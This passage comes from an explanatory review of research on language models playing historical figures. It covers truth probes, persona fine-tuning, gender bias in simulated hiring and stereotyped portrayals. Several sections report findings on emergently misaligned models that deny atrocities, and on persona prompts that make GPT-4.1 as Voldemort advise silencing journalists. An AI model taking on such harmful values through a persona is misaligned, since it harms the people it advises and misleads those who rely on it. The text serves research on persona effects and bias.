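The shifts are not strictly comparable. The 0.12 for character training is the rise in the period falsehoods relative to the rejected ones, and it was measured at an earlier layer than the 0.28. At the later layer, the rise is 0.20 with a new probe, 0.04 with the original model's probe, and 0.39 when that original probe is recalibrated. The direction of the change seems fairly secure, but its size seems less certain.

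The misaligned model's 0.28 is for statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible, including Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Its defence and reasoning rates cover 13 topics and were high even for harmless ones, such as which mountain is tallest. These two tests may therefore have partly measured a general reluctance to back down.

The amount of training does not seem to explain the difference. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a simulated Ada Lovelace with the same settings and number of examples as the misaligned model. Her period falsehoods moved 0.17 towards "true", while the misaligned model's falsehoods moved 0.44. Lovelace defended her falsehoods 3.3% of the time, compared with 45.8% for the misaligned model. The researchers suspect that persona fine-tuning points the model to a character it already contains, while emergent misalignment changes its wider picture of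 the world.

### Period falsehoods are marked down less

Role-play had some effect on the probe scores. With the system prompt, scores fell for every kind of statement, including simple truths. At layer 30 of Llama, scores for rejected falsehoods fell by 1.88 points on the raw scale, and those for period falsehoods fell by 0.91. After persona fine-tuning, they fell by 1.67 and 0.07 respectively. At layer 56, which the researchers relied on more, the difference between the two kinds of falsehood was 0.86 with the system prompt and 0.93 after fine-tuning. It was positive for all 15 personas with both methods.

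Sturgeon and colleagues still call role-play shallow because the difference comes mainly from a fall in the scores of other statements. After fine-tuning, period falsehoods scored 0.43 on the calibrated scale, compared with 0.86 for statements that are true today and that the figure would have accepted. Training had raised the period falsehoods by only 0.05, which implies a starting score of about 0.38.

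The effect is also one-sided. A model that had taken on Darwin's outlook should doubt continental drift as well as accept the aether, but neither prompting nor persona fine-tuning lowered the scores for such modern truths more than for truths the figure would have accepted. Character training did so on Llama, and the trained models denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model.

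The selective effect itself is also uncertain for persona fine-tuning, because the difference at layer 56 disappears (−0.03) when measured with a new probe and the calibrated scale.

### Do the probes measure belief?

The main doubt is that a truth probe may respond to how plausible a statement sounds, or how well it fits the surrounding text. Victorian physics books state as fact that the aether exists, while almost any text that mentions the Sun orbiting the Earth treats the idea as a mistake. After a prompt full of Victorian detail, a claim that the aether exists fits better than a claim that the Sun orbits the Earth, whatever the model represents as true.

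*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows one way such a mix-up could arise. In a very small model, a true/false distinction can develop because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, so distinguishing the two kinds of text helps the model predict what comes next. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) also found that context that should be irrelevant to a statement's truth can noticeably change its probe score.

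Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge the problem but offer several replies. For one, they trained another probe to distinguish period falsehoods from rejected ones. That probe was 95.2% accurate, and its direction inside the model was almost unrelated to the truth probe's. This is good evidence that the truth probe is not simply detecting what Darwin would say, but weaker evidence that it is not detecting plausibility, which could be a third property.

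They also replaced the examples about the person's life with examples from other people's lives or with encyclopedia facts. On Llama, the difference between the two kinds of falsehood was 0.88 with the original examples, 0.67 with other people's lives, and about 0.35 with encyclopedia facts, so most of the effect did not depend on the particular person. On the smaller Qwen 3 8B, only the original examples produced a positive difference.

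The third reply is that probe scores correlate with the models' behaviour. The persona-tuned models defended about 7% of statements with fairly low probe scores and 27% of those with fairly high ones. Plausible statements might score higher on the probe and also be defended more often, so the researchers repeated the analysis using the change in each score after training. The correlation remained but was weak, at 0.15.

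Later work gives reasons for both more and less confidence. In September 2026, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested probes on models playing 15 characters with false beliefs, among them a Ptolemaic astronomer and a chemist who believes in phlogiston. The models had produced the falsehoods themselves, whereas in the Darwin study the user stated them. (Sturgeon and colleagues report that putting the statements in the model's turn made little difference.)

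Each probe was scored on how often it ranked a true answer above a false one, where 0.5 is guessing. When true and false answers followed the same persona prompt, an ordinary truth probe scored only 0.61 on Llama 3.3 70B. A probe that von Klinski and colleagues had also trained on cases where the model was told to give a wrong answer scored 0.98. The model therefore still contains information about modern truth while it plays the astronomer, which supports the view that role-play leaves that information largely intact. The result does not show how much the model uses the information when it answers.

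The ordinary probe's main weakness seems to be that it rates answers as truer when they follow instructions. When the right answer broke a formatting rule and the wrong answer followed it, the probe scored 0.07, so it nearly always rated the wrong answer as truer. It scored 0.98 when the context only made false answers more likely. A Darwin prompt calls for period beliefs, so some of the selective effect might also come from this weakness, though that is less likely when the user makes the claim.

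A probe's performance also depends on which layer it uses. Sturgeon and colleagues found that their probe, trained on plain text, worked well on chat-formatted text at layer 56 of Llama (0.92) but did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. The ordinary probe that scored 0.61 used layer 18, which may partly explain its poor result. Some of the evidence about Darwin and the others is weaker for the same reason, because the breakdown by statement type and the tests with encyclopedia facts both used layer 30.

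A long conversation may affect a model more than a prompt does. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, replayed conversations in which a chatbot starts claiming that it is conscious or divine. In Gemma 3 27B, the probe's classifications reversed for questions about these subjects but hardly changed for general science questions. When the model read a dialogue between two chatbots arguing about whether they were conscious, the classifications switched back and forth with the speaker. A story clearly presented as fiction had much less effect.

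Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-play, since a lasting change of belief would not reverse each time the speaker changed. It also means the small shifts in the Darwin study may not hold after an hour of talking about the aether. Nobody seems to have tested this with a historical figure.

Another test is whether a supposed belief predicts what a model does. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models for probabilities, decisions and bets about the same uncertain facts. For the most capable models, a single number inferred from some of the answers predicted the others well. The study did not include historical personas, but a similar test could show whether a simulated Darwin who says the aether exists would also bet that it does.

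They also found that a model's beliefs, in this sense, can change as it reasons, so it sometimes makes sense to attribute them to one conversation rather than to the whole model. The philosopher David Chalmers similarly thinks, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, that we talk to "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs", each tied to the memory of a particular conversation. If he is right, the Darwin in one conversation might have a quasi-belief that the aether exists, even though the underlying model represents that claim as false.

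### Taking on a name and taking on values

A persona can also change what a model will do. *Personascope* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures this separately from how fully the model adopts the character, scoring each from 0 to 1 without a truth probe. The adoption score depends on whether the model introduces itself as the character, denies being an AI and stays in role when told to drop it. The value-drift score rises when the model helps with harmful requests or gives worse answers to moral questions.

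They tested Voldemort, Stalin, Darth Vader and Marie Curie on GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B. The results for Voldemort on GPT-4.1 show how much the method matters:

| How GPT-4.1 became Voldemort | Adoption | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 examples about his life | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| "You are Lord Voldemort." | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| System prompt telling it to answer in character | 0.99 | 0.64 |

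When asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version made with examples refused, although it had introduced itself as Voldemort. The version told to answer in character suggested turning the public against the journalists. When the prompt gave only Voldemort's name, the model took on his identity but much less of his conduct. Berczi and colleagues tested the bare name only with Voldemort. If the same is true of Stalin, an experiment that uses only the prompt "You are Stalin" could underestimate how a fuller prompt would change the model's behaviour.

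The simulated Curie had high adoption and almost no value drift. But the drift score measures almost only harmful or misaligned answers, so she could become much blunter, or give medical advice from 1910, with little effect on the score.

In all tests, no model showed high value drift without also adopting the identity. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed the least. With a system prompt, its adoption score for Voldemort was 0.35, compared with 0.96 for Llama. Claude rarely refused the questions about who it was, but often answered them as an ordinary assistant.

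For both Voldemort and Stalin, a system prompt made GPT-4.1 adopt the identity at least as fully as fine-tuning did. Sturgeon and colleagues found that fine-tuning made Llama's answers sound more in character than a prompt alone, but they used different training data and questions, so the results may not conflict. Most of the Personascope scores rest on only eight samples per question, and the wording of the questions had a large effect. When Berczi and colleagues replaced leading questions with the open ones used for their main results, Voldemort justified his claims in character 55% of the time, down from 94%.

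## Do simulated figures make stereotyped decisions about other people?

Playing a character can change how a language model treats other people, not just how it describes itself. The main evidence about historical figures comes from the hiring study by Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, in which a small model had to choose between a man and a woman for the same job. Playing nearly any of the figures made the model choose women more often. Playing some of them also made it divide women and men more sharply between occupations, but that division almost disappeared when it played Stalin.

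### The hiring task

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi used 332,044 English-language job ads that were active on India's National Career Services portal between July 2020 and November 2022. Most were for full-time jobs in services, and the median ad was 65 words long. For each ad, they gave Llama 3.1 8B the job title and description and asked which of two applicants, Mr. X and Ms. X, it would call for an interview. The prompt described the applicants as "both having same skills and background" and asked for "a short two word answer". The applicants had no first names or work history and differed only in gender.

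The researchers simulated each historical figure by adding one sentence to the start of the prompt, such as "Imagine you are Albert Einstein", and leaving the rest unchanged. The prompt did not describe Einstein's views or explain why he was recruiting in India. The 99 names came from the 1999 television list, with a few changes. The researchers dropped the Beatles and split Watson and Crick into two people, but kept the Wright Brothers as a single recruiter.

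Their simplest measure is the female callback rate:

female callback rate = N(Ms.) / (N(Ms.) + N(Mr.))

N(Ms.) is the number of ads for which the model chose the woman, and N(Mr.) is the number for which it chose the man. Neither number includes ads the model declined to answer. The researchers left Hitler out of most of the analysis because the model refused almost every ad when playing him.

With no persona, the model chose the woman for 41% of the ads it answered. When it played Mary Wollstonecraft, who wrote *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* in 1792, it chose the woman for 99%. The rate was 94% to 95% for Margaret Sanger, Eleanor Roosevelt, and the American suffrage campaigners Susan B. Anthony and Elizabeth Stanton. Wollstonecraft argued that women should have the same education as men, but that gives little reason to reject nearly every equally qualified man. The model seems to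 have chosen women almost every time because she was known for defending them.

Only Ronald Reagan, Elizabeth I, Machiavelli and the film director D. W. Griffith lowered the rate, all slightly. Even Genghis Khan and Napoleon raised it, so part of the increase may come from the words "Imagine you are" and have little to do with the person named. Running the same prompt with an invented name or "a recruiter" would show how large that part is.

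### Measuring how jobs are divided

A callback rate does not show whether the model picks women for some kinds of job and men for others. To measure this, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi matched each ad to an occupation in the official American classification, which has 867 of them, by comparing the text of the ad with descriptions of the occupations. They then calculated the dissimilarity index:

D = ½ × Σ |Fₒ/F − Mₒ/M|

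F is the number of ads for which the model chose the woman, and Fₒ is the number of those in occupation o. M and Mₒ are the same counts for men, and the sum runs over all occupations. The index is 0 if the women and men picked are spread across occupations in the same way, and 1 if they have no occupation in common.

Suppose there are only two occupations, nursing and construction. Of the women picked, 60% are in nursing and 40% in construction. Of the men picked, 40% are in nursing and 60% in construction. The shares differ by 0.2 in each occupation, which adds up to 0.4. Half of that is 0.2, so a fifth of the women would have to move from nursing to construction for the two groups to match.

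A model can have both a high callback rate for women and a high index. If it chooses between a man and a woman for 100 nursing ads and 100 building ads, and picks the woman for every nursing job and 90 of the building jobs, its female callback rate is 95%. But all ten men it picks are in construction, compared with 90 of the 190 women, so the index is 0.53. A model that chose at random for each ad would have a callback rate of about 50% and an index close to 0.

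Without a persona, Llama 3.1 followed gender stereotypes when choosing between a man and a woman for a job. It chose the woman for 31% of ads in construction and 50% in personal care. It was more likely to choose her when an ad mentioned empathy or flexible hours, and less likely when it mentioned supervision, night shifts or travel. About 2% of the ads specified a man or a woman, and the model usually chose accordingly. The pattern remained when the researchers removed those ads.

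### Comparing figures at the same callback rate

Comparing Wollstonecraft's index directly with that of a figure who picks women half the time would be misleading. Her callback rate for women is 99%, so men make up only 1% of her picks, and a handful of occupations could determine the result. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi therefore adjusted every persona to a 50% callback rate for women.

They did this using the probability the model gave to "Ms." for each ad, or one minus the probability of "Mr." when it had answered "Mr. X". Normally, one might count the woman as chosen when this probability is above 0.5. The researchers instead moved the cut-off up or down until about half of the answered ads counted as picks for the woman, then recalculated the index.

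This table gives the index and the gap in advertised pay after the adjustment. It includes some of the runs in which the researchers gave the model a personality description instead of a name.

| Persona | Dissimilarity index | Pay in jobs where the model picks women, compared with men |
|---|---|---|
| Joseph Stalin | 3.8% | about the same |
| Low conscientiousness | 4.5% | 1.8 log points higher |
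| Low emotional stability | 5.7% | 5.7 log points lower |
| Low agreeableness | 14.3% | 36 log points lower |
| None | about 25% | about 9 log points lower |
| Marie Curie | 32–33% | at least 43 log points lower |
| High conscientiousness | about 35% | 61 log points lower |

The simulated Curie divided jobs by sex more than the model did without a persona, which is strange because Curie won two Nobel Prizes in science. Einstein, Leonardo da Vinci, Michelangelo, Picasso and Jonas Salk, who developed a polio vaccine, have about the same index as Curie. Mao's is 8.5%.

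The pattern was much weaker in the model's actual answers than in its probabilities. Without a persona, the index was 8.25% when based on the answers and 25% when based on the probabilities. Raising the callback rate from 41% to 50% explains hardly any of the difference, because the probability-based index was already about 24% at the original rate. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi attribute the difference to a noisy link between the model's probabilities and the words it produced.

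Suppose there are equal numbers of nursing and building ads, and the model gives "Ms." a probability of 0.55 for every nursing ad and 0.45 for every building ad. If the software picks answers at random using those probabilities, the index is 0.1. With a cut-off at 0.5, every nursing job goes to a woman and every building job to a man, so the index is 1. The adjusted index is useful for comparing the leanings behind the answers, but the values for Einstein and Curie probably overstate how sharply their actual picks were divided.

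### Why did Stalin divide jobs so little?

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi suggest that communism explains the low index for Stalin and Mao. Communist movements often encouraged women to take paid work, and the index also tends to be lower for Marx and Lenin. The explanation is plausible, since the model's training text presumably includes a good deal about Soviet women in factories.

Alternatively, the simulated Stalin may have answered almost at random. The model refused more than half of the ads in that role, leaving about 141,000. If these were spread evenly over 300 occupations, tossing a coin for each ad would give an index of about 3.7%, because the split within each occupation would rarely be even. The index would be about 2% with 100 occupations and about 6% with all 867. Stalin's reported index of 3.8% falls within this range. Mao's is higher than chance alone would produce by the same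 calculation.

The researchers found no pay gap for Stalin, which is also what coin tosses would produce. His index was lowest at a callback rate of 50% and rose on either side. Chance could contribute to this too, because away from 50% one sex gets fewer picks, so its spread across occupations is more uneven.

The personality runs are another reason to take this possibility seriously. The two descriptions that made the model sound disengaged or anxious had the lowest indices. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi accept that less stereotyping in those runs may be arbitrary and could come with worse recommendations. The same may be true of the simulated Stalin. Researchers could test this by including some ads where one applicant is clearly better qualified and checking whether he picks that applicant.

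Refusals could also make the simulated Stalin look more even-handed than he was, if the model mostly declined the job ads where it leaned most strongly towards one sex. Comparing the figures only on the ads that all of them answered would remove most of this problem.

### Wages

The wage gap compares the advertised pay of different jobs, so it does not mean that the model offered a woman less for the same job. The gap is in log points, which are close to percentages only when the gap is small. A gap of 9 log points means about 9% less pay, but a gap of 43 means about 35% less. Only 36% of the ads gave a salary.

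After the adjustment to equal callbacks, the pay gap was largest for Joan of Arc, the Wright Brothers, Gutenberg, Charlie Chaplin and Curie, at 43 to over 50 log points. It was close to zero for Wollstonecraft, Stanton, Gandhi, Mandela, Stalin, Peter the Great, Elvis Presley and J. Robert Oppenheimer. When the model played Sanger or Lenin, the jobs for which it chose women paid more than those for which it chose men, by about 10 log points for Sanger and 6 for Lenin.

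Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi argue that playing celebrated figures weakens the model's safeguards and leads to more stereotyped answers. The wage results give this only mixed support, since the gap is no larger for Gandhi and Mandela than for Stalin. The index fits the argument better, with Einstein and Leonardo near the top and Stalin and Mao at the bottom, but the low scores may partly reflect random answers.

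Differences in contract type may also explain some of the pay gap. Without a persona, a small gap remained in the model's actual answers, but it disappeared when the researchers compared similar jobs in the same occupation and state. Whether a job was full-time, part-time or an internship mattered especially. The researchers didn't repeat this comparison with personas, so Curie's gap of 43 log points could be much smaller among similar jobs.

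### Does perceived personality explain the choices?

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi also tested whether a figure's personality, as the same model rated it, predicted these results. Their regression for the dissimilarity index was:

D = b₀ + b₁(openness) + b₂(conscientiousness) + b₃(extraversion) + b₄(agreeableness) + b₅(emotional stability) + b₆(female callback rate)

Each b is a number fitted to the data. For instance, b₁ is the change in the index when a figure's openness rating rises by one point and everything else in the equation stays the same. The index was calculated for each figure at many cut-offs, only cut-offs with callback rates between 10% and 90% were kept, and every figure was given equal weight.

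Each one-point rise in a figure's openness rating was associated with an index 2.85 percentage points higher, compared with 2.23 points higher for agreeableness and 1.14 points lower for extraversion. In separate regressions, figures rated one point more open also had a female callback rate 9.42 points higher and a wage gap about 3.2 log points larger.

These links account for only part of the differences between figures. Curie's openness rating is 5.4 and Stalin's is 2.15. Their openness, agreeableness and extraversion ratings together predict a difference of about 10 points in the index, but the actual difference is about 29. The accuracy of the ratings is also doubtful.

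The personality descriptions are a better test because the researchers chose the trait instead of relying on a rating. The two methods gave consistent results for agreeableness, with an index of 14.3% for a disagreeable persona and about 25% to 26% for an agreeable one. They gave different results for openness, where the descriptions had little effect (32% for high and 30% for low). Conscientiousness descriptions had the largest effect (35% for high and 4.5% for low), but the researchers report no significant link between conscientiousness and the index across historical figures.

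The claim in the study's abstract that less agreeable personas reduce stereotyping is true of the index, but the disagreeable persona had a much larger wage gap than the model without a persona (36 log points against about 9). It also chose women for only 11% of the jobs it answered. The persona's description includes immorality and selfishness as well as distrust, so "disagreeable" understates its character.

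### How far the results can be trusted

A model choosing between two options may pick one because it is listed first or last. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi checked for this by naming Ms. X before Mr. X and rerunning six models without a persona.

| Model | Female callback rate, Mr. X first | Female callback rate, Ms. X first |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 1.4% | 99.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 17.3% | 19.6% |
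| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.0% | 41.1% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 61.3% | 79.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 73.2% | 99.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.3% | 99.2% |

Ministral's apparent bias against women came almost entirely from its tendency to choose the first applicant. Llama 3.1 was the most stable model, which is partly why the researchers chose it for the personas. But its overall rate of choosing women could stay the same even if many individual choices changed, as long as about as many switched from the man to the woman as the reverse.

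The researchers do not seem to have repeated the check for the historical figures. The study reports 40,177,324 queries in total, which is exactly 121 runs through all the ads. Running 99 figures in both orders would have taken 198 runs. A total of 121 would fit 99 figures and ten personality descriptions run once each, plus six models run in both orders.

A persona could make the model more sensitive to the order of the options. Mr. X comes first in the published persona prompt, so the 99% callback rate for Ms. X under the Wollstonecraft persona could partly reflect a preference for the last option. Results for Llama 3, an earlier model from the same family, changed by 26 points when the order changed. Repeating the test for even a few of the figures with Ms. X first would show whether order is a serious problem here.

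The list of figures is also narrow. Only about six of the 99 are from outside Europe and North America, and 14 are women. A list drawn up in India might produce different averages and would suit the job ads better.

A different wording could change the results too. The prompt includes an instruction to imagine being the figure, but none to reason as that person or consider their views. A fuller prompt might have had a larger effect, as the Voldemort tests suggest. The forced choice, on the other hand, makes the effect look larger than it would be in real recruitment. When two applicants are equal, a very slight preference is enough to decide every case, whereas in practice it would usually matter only when candidates were close.

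There is also no record of how any of these people would have hired, so the simulated choices are evidence about the model, not the historical figures.

### Hiring audits in 2026

The hiring study used small models from 2024, and more recent audits disagree on which sex language models favour. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 13 models on 48,048 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name was a man's or a woman's. The model played a hiring manager and answered a single "yes" or "no" on whether to call each applicant.

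GPT-3.5, from 2023, called male applicants more often than female applicants, by 1.92 percentage points. Ten of the 12 newer models favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and the other two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini, showed no clear difference. GPT-3.5 also favoured applicants with typically white names, while the newer models either favoured those with typically Black names or showed no clear gap. Gao and colleagues think changes in training after 2023 may be responsible, though only one of their models dates from that year.

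Their audit includes Llama 3.1 8B, the model that played the historical figures. The model favoured women by 0.84 points when it judged one application at a time, although it had picked men 59% of the time in the forced choice. The jobs and countries also differed, so the format may not be the only reason for the change. The two applications in a pair received different decisions 14% of the time, but most of these differences cancelled out, so the average gap can be small even when many decisions depend on a name.

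*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarises a preregistered study by Vohra and Ravikiran in which format also mattered. They compared hiring, lending and medical triage applications that differed only by name. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests. Whether the model rated or ranked applicants affected the results about as much as demographic group did.

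Averages can also hide stereotyping by occupation, which the dissimilarity index measures. In November 2026, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published an experiment with six models and 35,280 generated résumés for 98 occupations. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) reports that the average gap in screening scores was close to zero, but women were at a disadvantage in some male-dominated occupations and at an advantage in some female-dominated ones.

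The differences were small. In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, puts them at about 2.7% of the score in the most segregated occupations. But in occupations where fewer than 10% of workers are women, a woman was 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass the first screening. He thinks these opposite effects explain why earlier audits contradicted one another. They might also be in the results of Gao and colleagues, who report only an average across jobs for each model.

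Models may not need existing stereotypes to divide people in this way. Sky TG24's *Quando l'AI discrimina nei colloqui di lavoro* (2026) describes a study from Princeton and the University of Chicago in which models took part in a hiring simulation with invented ethnic groups. As the models gained experience, they began to assign the groups to different occupations, and did so more than people did. In the study of historical figures, each ad was a separate question, so such learning could not have caused the pattern.

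*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models rated women as more qualified and were up to three times as likely to hire them, but recommended lower pay for them than for men with identical résumés. Some models offered women about 89 cents for every dollar they offered men.

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found a smaller gap in the same direction. They made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary for each. Estimates for the male versions were 1.0% to 2.8% higher on average. The two versions also used different descriptive words, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. In a follow-up with 300 résumés, those words raised the estimate for men in all eight combinations of model and persona, while the name, title and pronouns clearly did so in only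 four.

Of the recent audits, this one is the closest to the work on historical figures, because Keita and colleagues also changed who was judging. The models played either an ordinary recruiter under time pressure with no training in avoiding bias, or a senior expert with fairness training and a standard method for setting pay. The audit compared the two personas for each of five models under three instructions about which parts of the résumé to consider. The expert persona significantly narrowed the gap between men and women in seven of these 15 comparisons and widened it in two. When the instruction was to consider the whole résumé, the gap changed significantly between personas only for GPT-3.5.

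Telling a model directly to be fair may not work much better. Carrasco Farré notes that in the November experiment, an instruction to be neutral had almost no effect, while an instruction to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%. Simulating Wollstonecraft may have worked like the instruction to favour women, pushing nearly every choice towards the woman whatever the job.

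## Are the figures themselves reduced to stereotypes?

A model can judge job applicants fairly and still portray the person it is playing as a stereotype. Suppose a pupil asks a simulated Marie Curie about cycling holidays. The real Curie went on one with her husband after their wedding in 1895, so she has a specific trip to talk about. If the model instead dwells on how hard it is for a woman to travel, or turns to radium, it has reduced her to her gender or her reputation.

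The simulated Mary Wollstonecraft who picked the woman for almost every job was flattened into her reputation. Researchers have studied flattening into a group much more closely, but the main experiments used anonymous personas, such as "an Asian woman" or "a survivor of a mine collapse", rather than named historical people. Their results may not fully apply to someone like Curie.

### Words that mark out a group

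In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write 2,700 portraits of imaginary people of five ethnic groups and three genders, using prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." They then looked for marked words, which a model uses much more often for one group than for a group that English texts tend to treat as the default. They took white people and men as the defaults, so a word counted as marked for Black women only if the model used it much more often for them than for either default group.

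To decide whether a word stands out, they compared its odds in the two sets of portraits. Leaving out an adjustment for how common the word is in the other portraits, the calculation is:

δ = ln(a / (n − a)) − ln(b / (m − b))

z = δ / √(1/a + 1/b)

Here a is the number of times the word appears in the group's portraits, n is the total number of words in those portraits, and b and m are the same counts for the default group. A word counts as marked if z is above 1.96. If "resilience" appeared 40 times in 10,000 words about women and twice in 10,000 words about men, z would be about 4.1. If it appeared only four times in the words about women, z would be 0.8, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

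The marked words for Black women included "strength" and "resilience", and those for Asian women included "petite" and "delicate". Portraits of Middle Eastern people often mentioned religion, while the words for white people were mostly plain descriptions of their looks, such as "blue" and "blonde". None of the top words was negative, but Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky argue that the words still do harm, because they define people by their group and because expecting Black women to be resilient can make their hardships seem normal.

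They also compared the models' portraits with answers that Black and white Americans had written to the same prompt in an earlier study. The models used more words from a published list of stereotypes than the people did, but only words that sounded neutral or positive. The list was also an imperfect measure, since GPT-3.5 used more of the Black stereotype words in its white portraits than in its Black ones, partly because it described white men as "tall" and "athletic" too.

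More recent models behave similarly, according to Penn State's *Chatbots overemphasize sociodemographic stereotypes, researchers report* (2026). Researchers there asked 141 real people and more than 1,500 simulated ones, played by models including GPT-4o, about their lives. A simulated 50-year-old African American woman talked about gospel music, tough love, social justice and natural hair care. A real person might mention one or two of these, but the real participants talked more about things like work, parenting and their health.

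Researchers would have to adapt the marked-words method for famous people, because a marked word may accurately describe the person. Harriet Tubman escaped from slavery and went back to lead others out, so a portrait of her that never mentioned strength would be odd. A better sign of stereotyping would be a simulated Tubman who sounds much like a simulated Rosa Parks.

### Measuring caricature

A portrait can be distinctive without being a caricature. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) defines a caricature as a portrait that makes the person recognisable (individuation) and emphasises their typical traits more than the topic calls for (exaggeration). A simulated Newton is recognisable if he uses mathematics to answer a question about gravity, but he becomes a caricature if he answers a question about breakfast by describing a falling apple.

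The method compares three sets of texts. In one, the persona comments on a topic. In another, an unspecified "person" comments on the same topic, and in the last, the persona speaks with no topic given. A classifier first checks whether the persona's comments differ from the unspecified person's. If they do, the researchers convert the texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and find the direction that leads from words typical of the topic to words typical of the persona. The exaggeration score is:

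exaggeration = (S − T) / (P − T)

S is how closely the persona's comments on the topic line up with that direction, on average. T is the same average for the unspecified person's comments, and P is the average for the persona when no topic is given. A simulated Curie talking about cycling would score close to 0 if she sounded like anyone else discussing it, and close to 1 if she talked about radium and Poland as she would with no topic.

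Cheng, Piccardi and Yang used GPT-4 to simulate forum comments and interview answers from 15 personas. In the forum comments, exaggeration was highest for broad, uncontroversial topics such as health, and much lower for specific ones. The most exaggerated personas in these comments were nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative people. Personas described only as men or women had low exaggeration scores but could still be stereotyped. For example, when given no topic, the simulated women wrote about things like how pleased they were with a new vacuum cleaner.

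If the finding about topics also holds for famous people, a pupil might get a less stereotyped Curie by asking how she measured faint radioactivity than by asking for her views on health. But the score would be hard to use for the radioactivity question. A portrait of Curie and a discussion of radioactivity share many typical words, so P and T would be close together, and small differences in wording could change the result a lot.

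### Why models flatten people

One explanation is that models learn about groups largely from outsiders. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) point out that online text rarely states who wrote it, and when a text mentions "a blind person", the writer may well be sighted. When they asked GPT-4 for a visually impaired person's view of immigration, its answer mentioned not being able to see the faces of people at the border. They add that training rewards a model for predicting the most likely text, which discourages less common views.

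One study compared four models from 2023 with 3,200 human participants, some of whom answered as themselves while others imitated a group they did not belong to. When asked what life is like in America as a white person, a nonbinary person or a person with impaired vision, the models mostly gave answers closer to the imitations than to what members of those groups said. The models' answers also varied less than people's. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes word choice more random, did not solve this. GPT-4's answers became incoherent before they were as varied in meaning as people's.

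The lack of variety persists in current models. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-6 Sol, against South Korean opinion surveys. Two simulated people of the same sex, age, education and region chose the same pair of options 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real people. Adding life stories to the personas' demographic details did not make their answers more accurate, as they were off by an average of 31 percentage points with the stories and 30 without.

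Those life stories belonged to invented people, so the model knew nothing about them beyond the prompt. A famous name could work better because the model can also draw on what it learned about that person in training. Texts rarely identify their author's group, but Napoleon's letters and proclamations carry his name. The model could still portray him mostly as outsiders see him, because other people have written much more about him than he wrote himself.

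### Names and interviews in the prompt

Even an ordinary name can make a portrayal less stereotyped. When Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson replaced "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre, the models' answers were often closer to what Black men themselves had written. Names helped less when the models portrayed white people. The researchers avoided the names of notable people, so this is not evidence about historical figures.

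Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, tested the wording of the prompt more systematically. They used five open models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families and 15 combinations of ethnicity and gender. Their nine types of prompt combined three ways of assigning a role with three ways of signalling the person's group:

| Part of the prompt | Versions |
|---|---|
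| Assigning the role | "You are…"; "Think of…"; an interview in which the persona has already answered questions about their identity |
| Signalling the group | A title and surname, such as "Ms. Garcia"; a description, such as "a Hispanic woman"; labelled categories, such as "a person of gender 'female'" |

Lutz and colleagues had the models write self-descriptions and short social media biographies. They then counted the marked words and measured semantic diversity, the average distance in meaning between answers for the same group. Nonbinary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas tended to have more marked words and less diversity. In all five models, self-descriptions had the fewest marked words when the prompt used a surname or the interview format. Both also generally made the answers more diverse, though the pattern was less clear for Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B.

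Some prompts led the models to answer in another language when they played Hispanic people, even though all the prompts were in English. When OLMo 2 32B was told to "think of" a person explicitly described as Hispanic, 98.8% of its self-descriptions were not in English, but with the interview format all of them were in English.

Larger models were not necessarily better. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B did worst on marked words and diversity, and OLMo 2 7B did best. These models come from different developers, so size may not be the reason. Models also sometimes mistook a surname associated with Black Americans for a French one, and described one Mr. Jeanbaptiste as a history enthusiast from Paris.

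The interview format would be easy to try with a historical figure. The prompt could show Gandhi answering a few questions about his life before the user asks a new one. Sturgeon and colleagues used similar examples to study whether a model takes on a figure's beliefs, but they did not measure stereotyping.

Semantic diversity would need a different interpretation for an individual than for a group. A hundred Hispanic women should give varied accounts of themselves, but a hundred conversations with the same simulated Curie should agree about her life. Measuring how much the simulated Curie differs from other simulated women scientists would be more useful.

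### Two perspectives on each event

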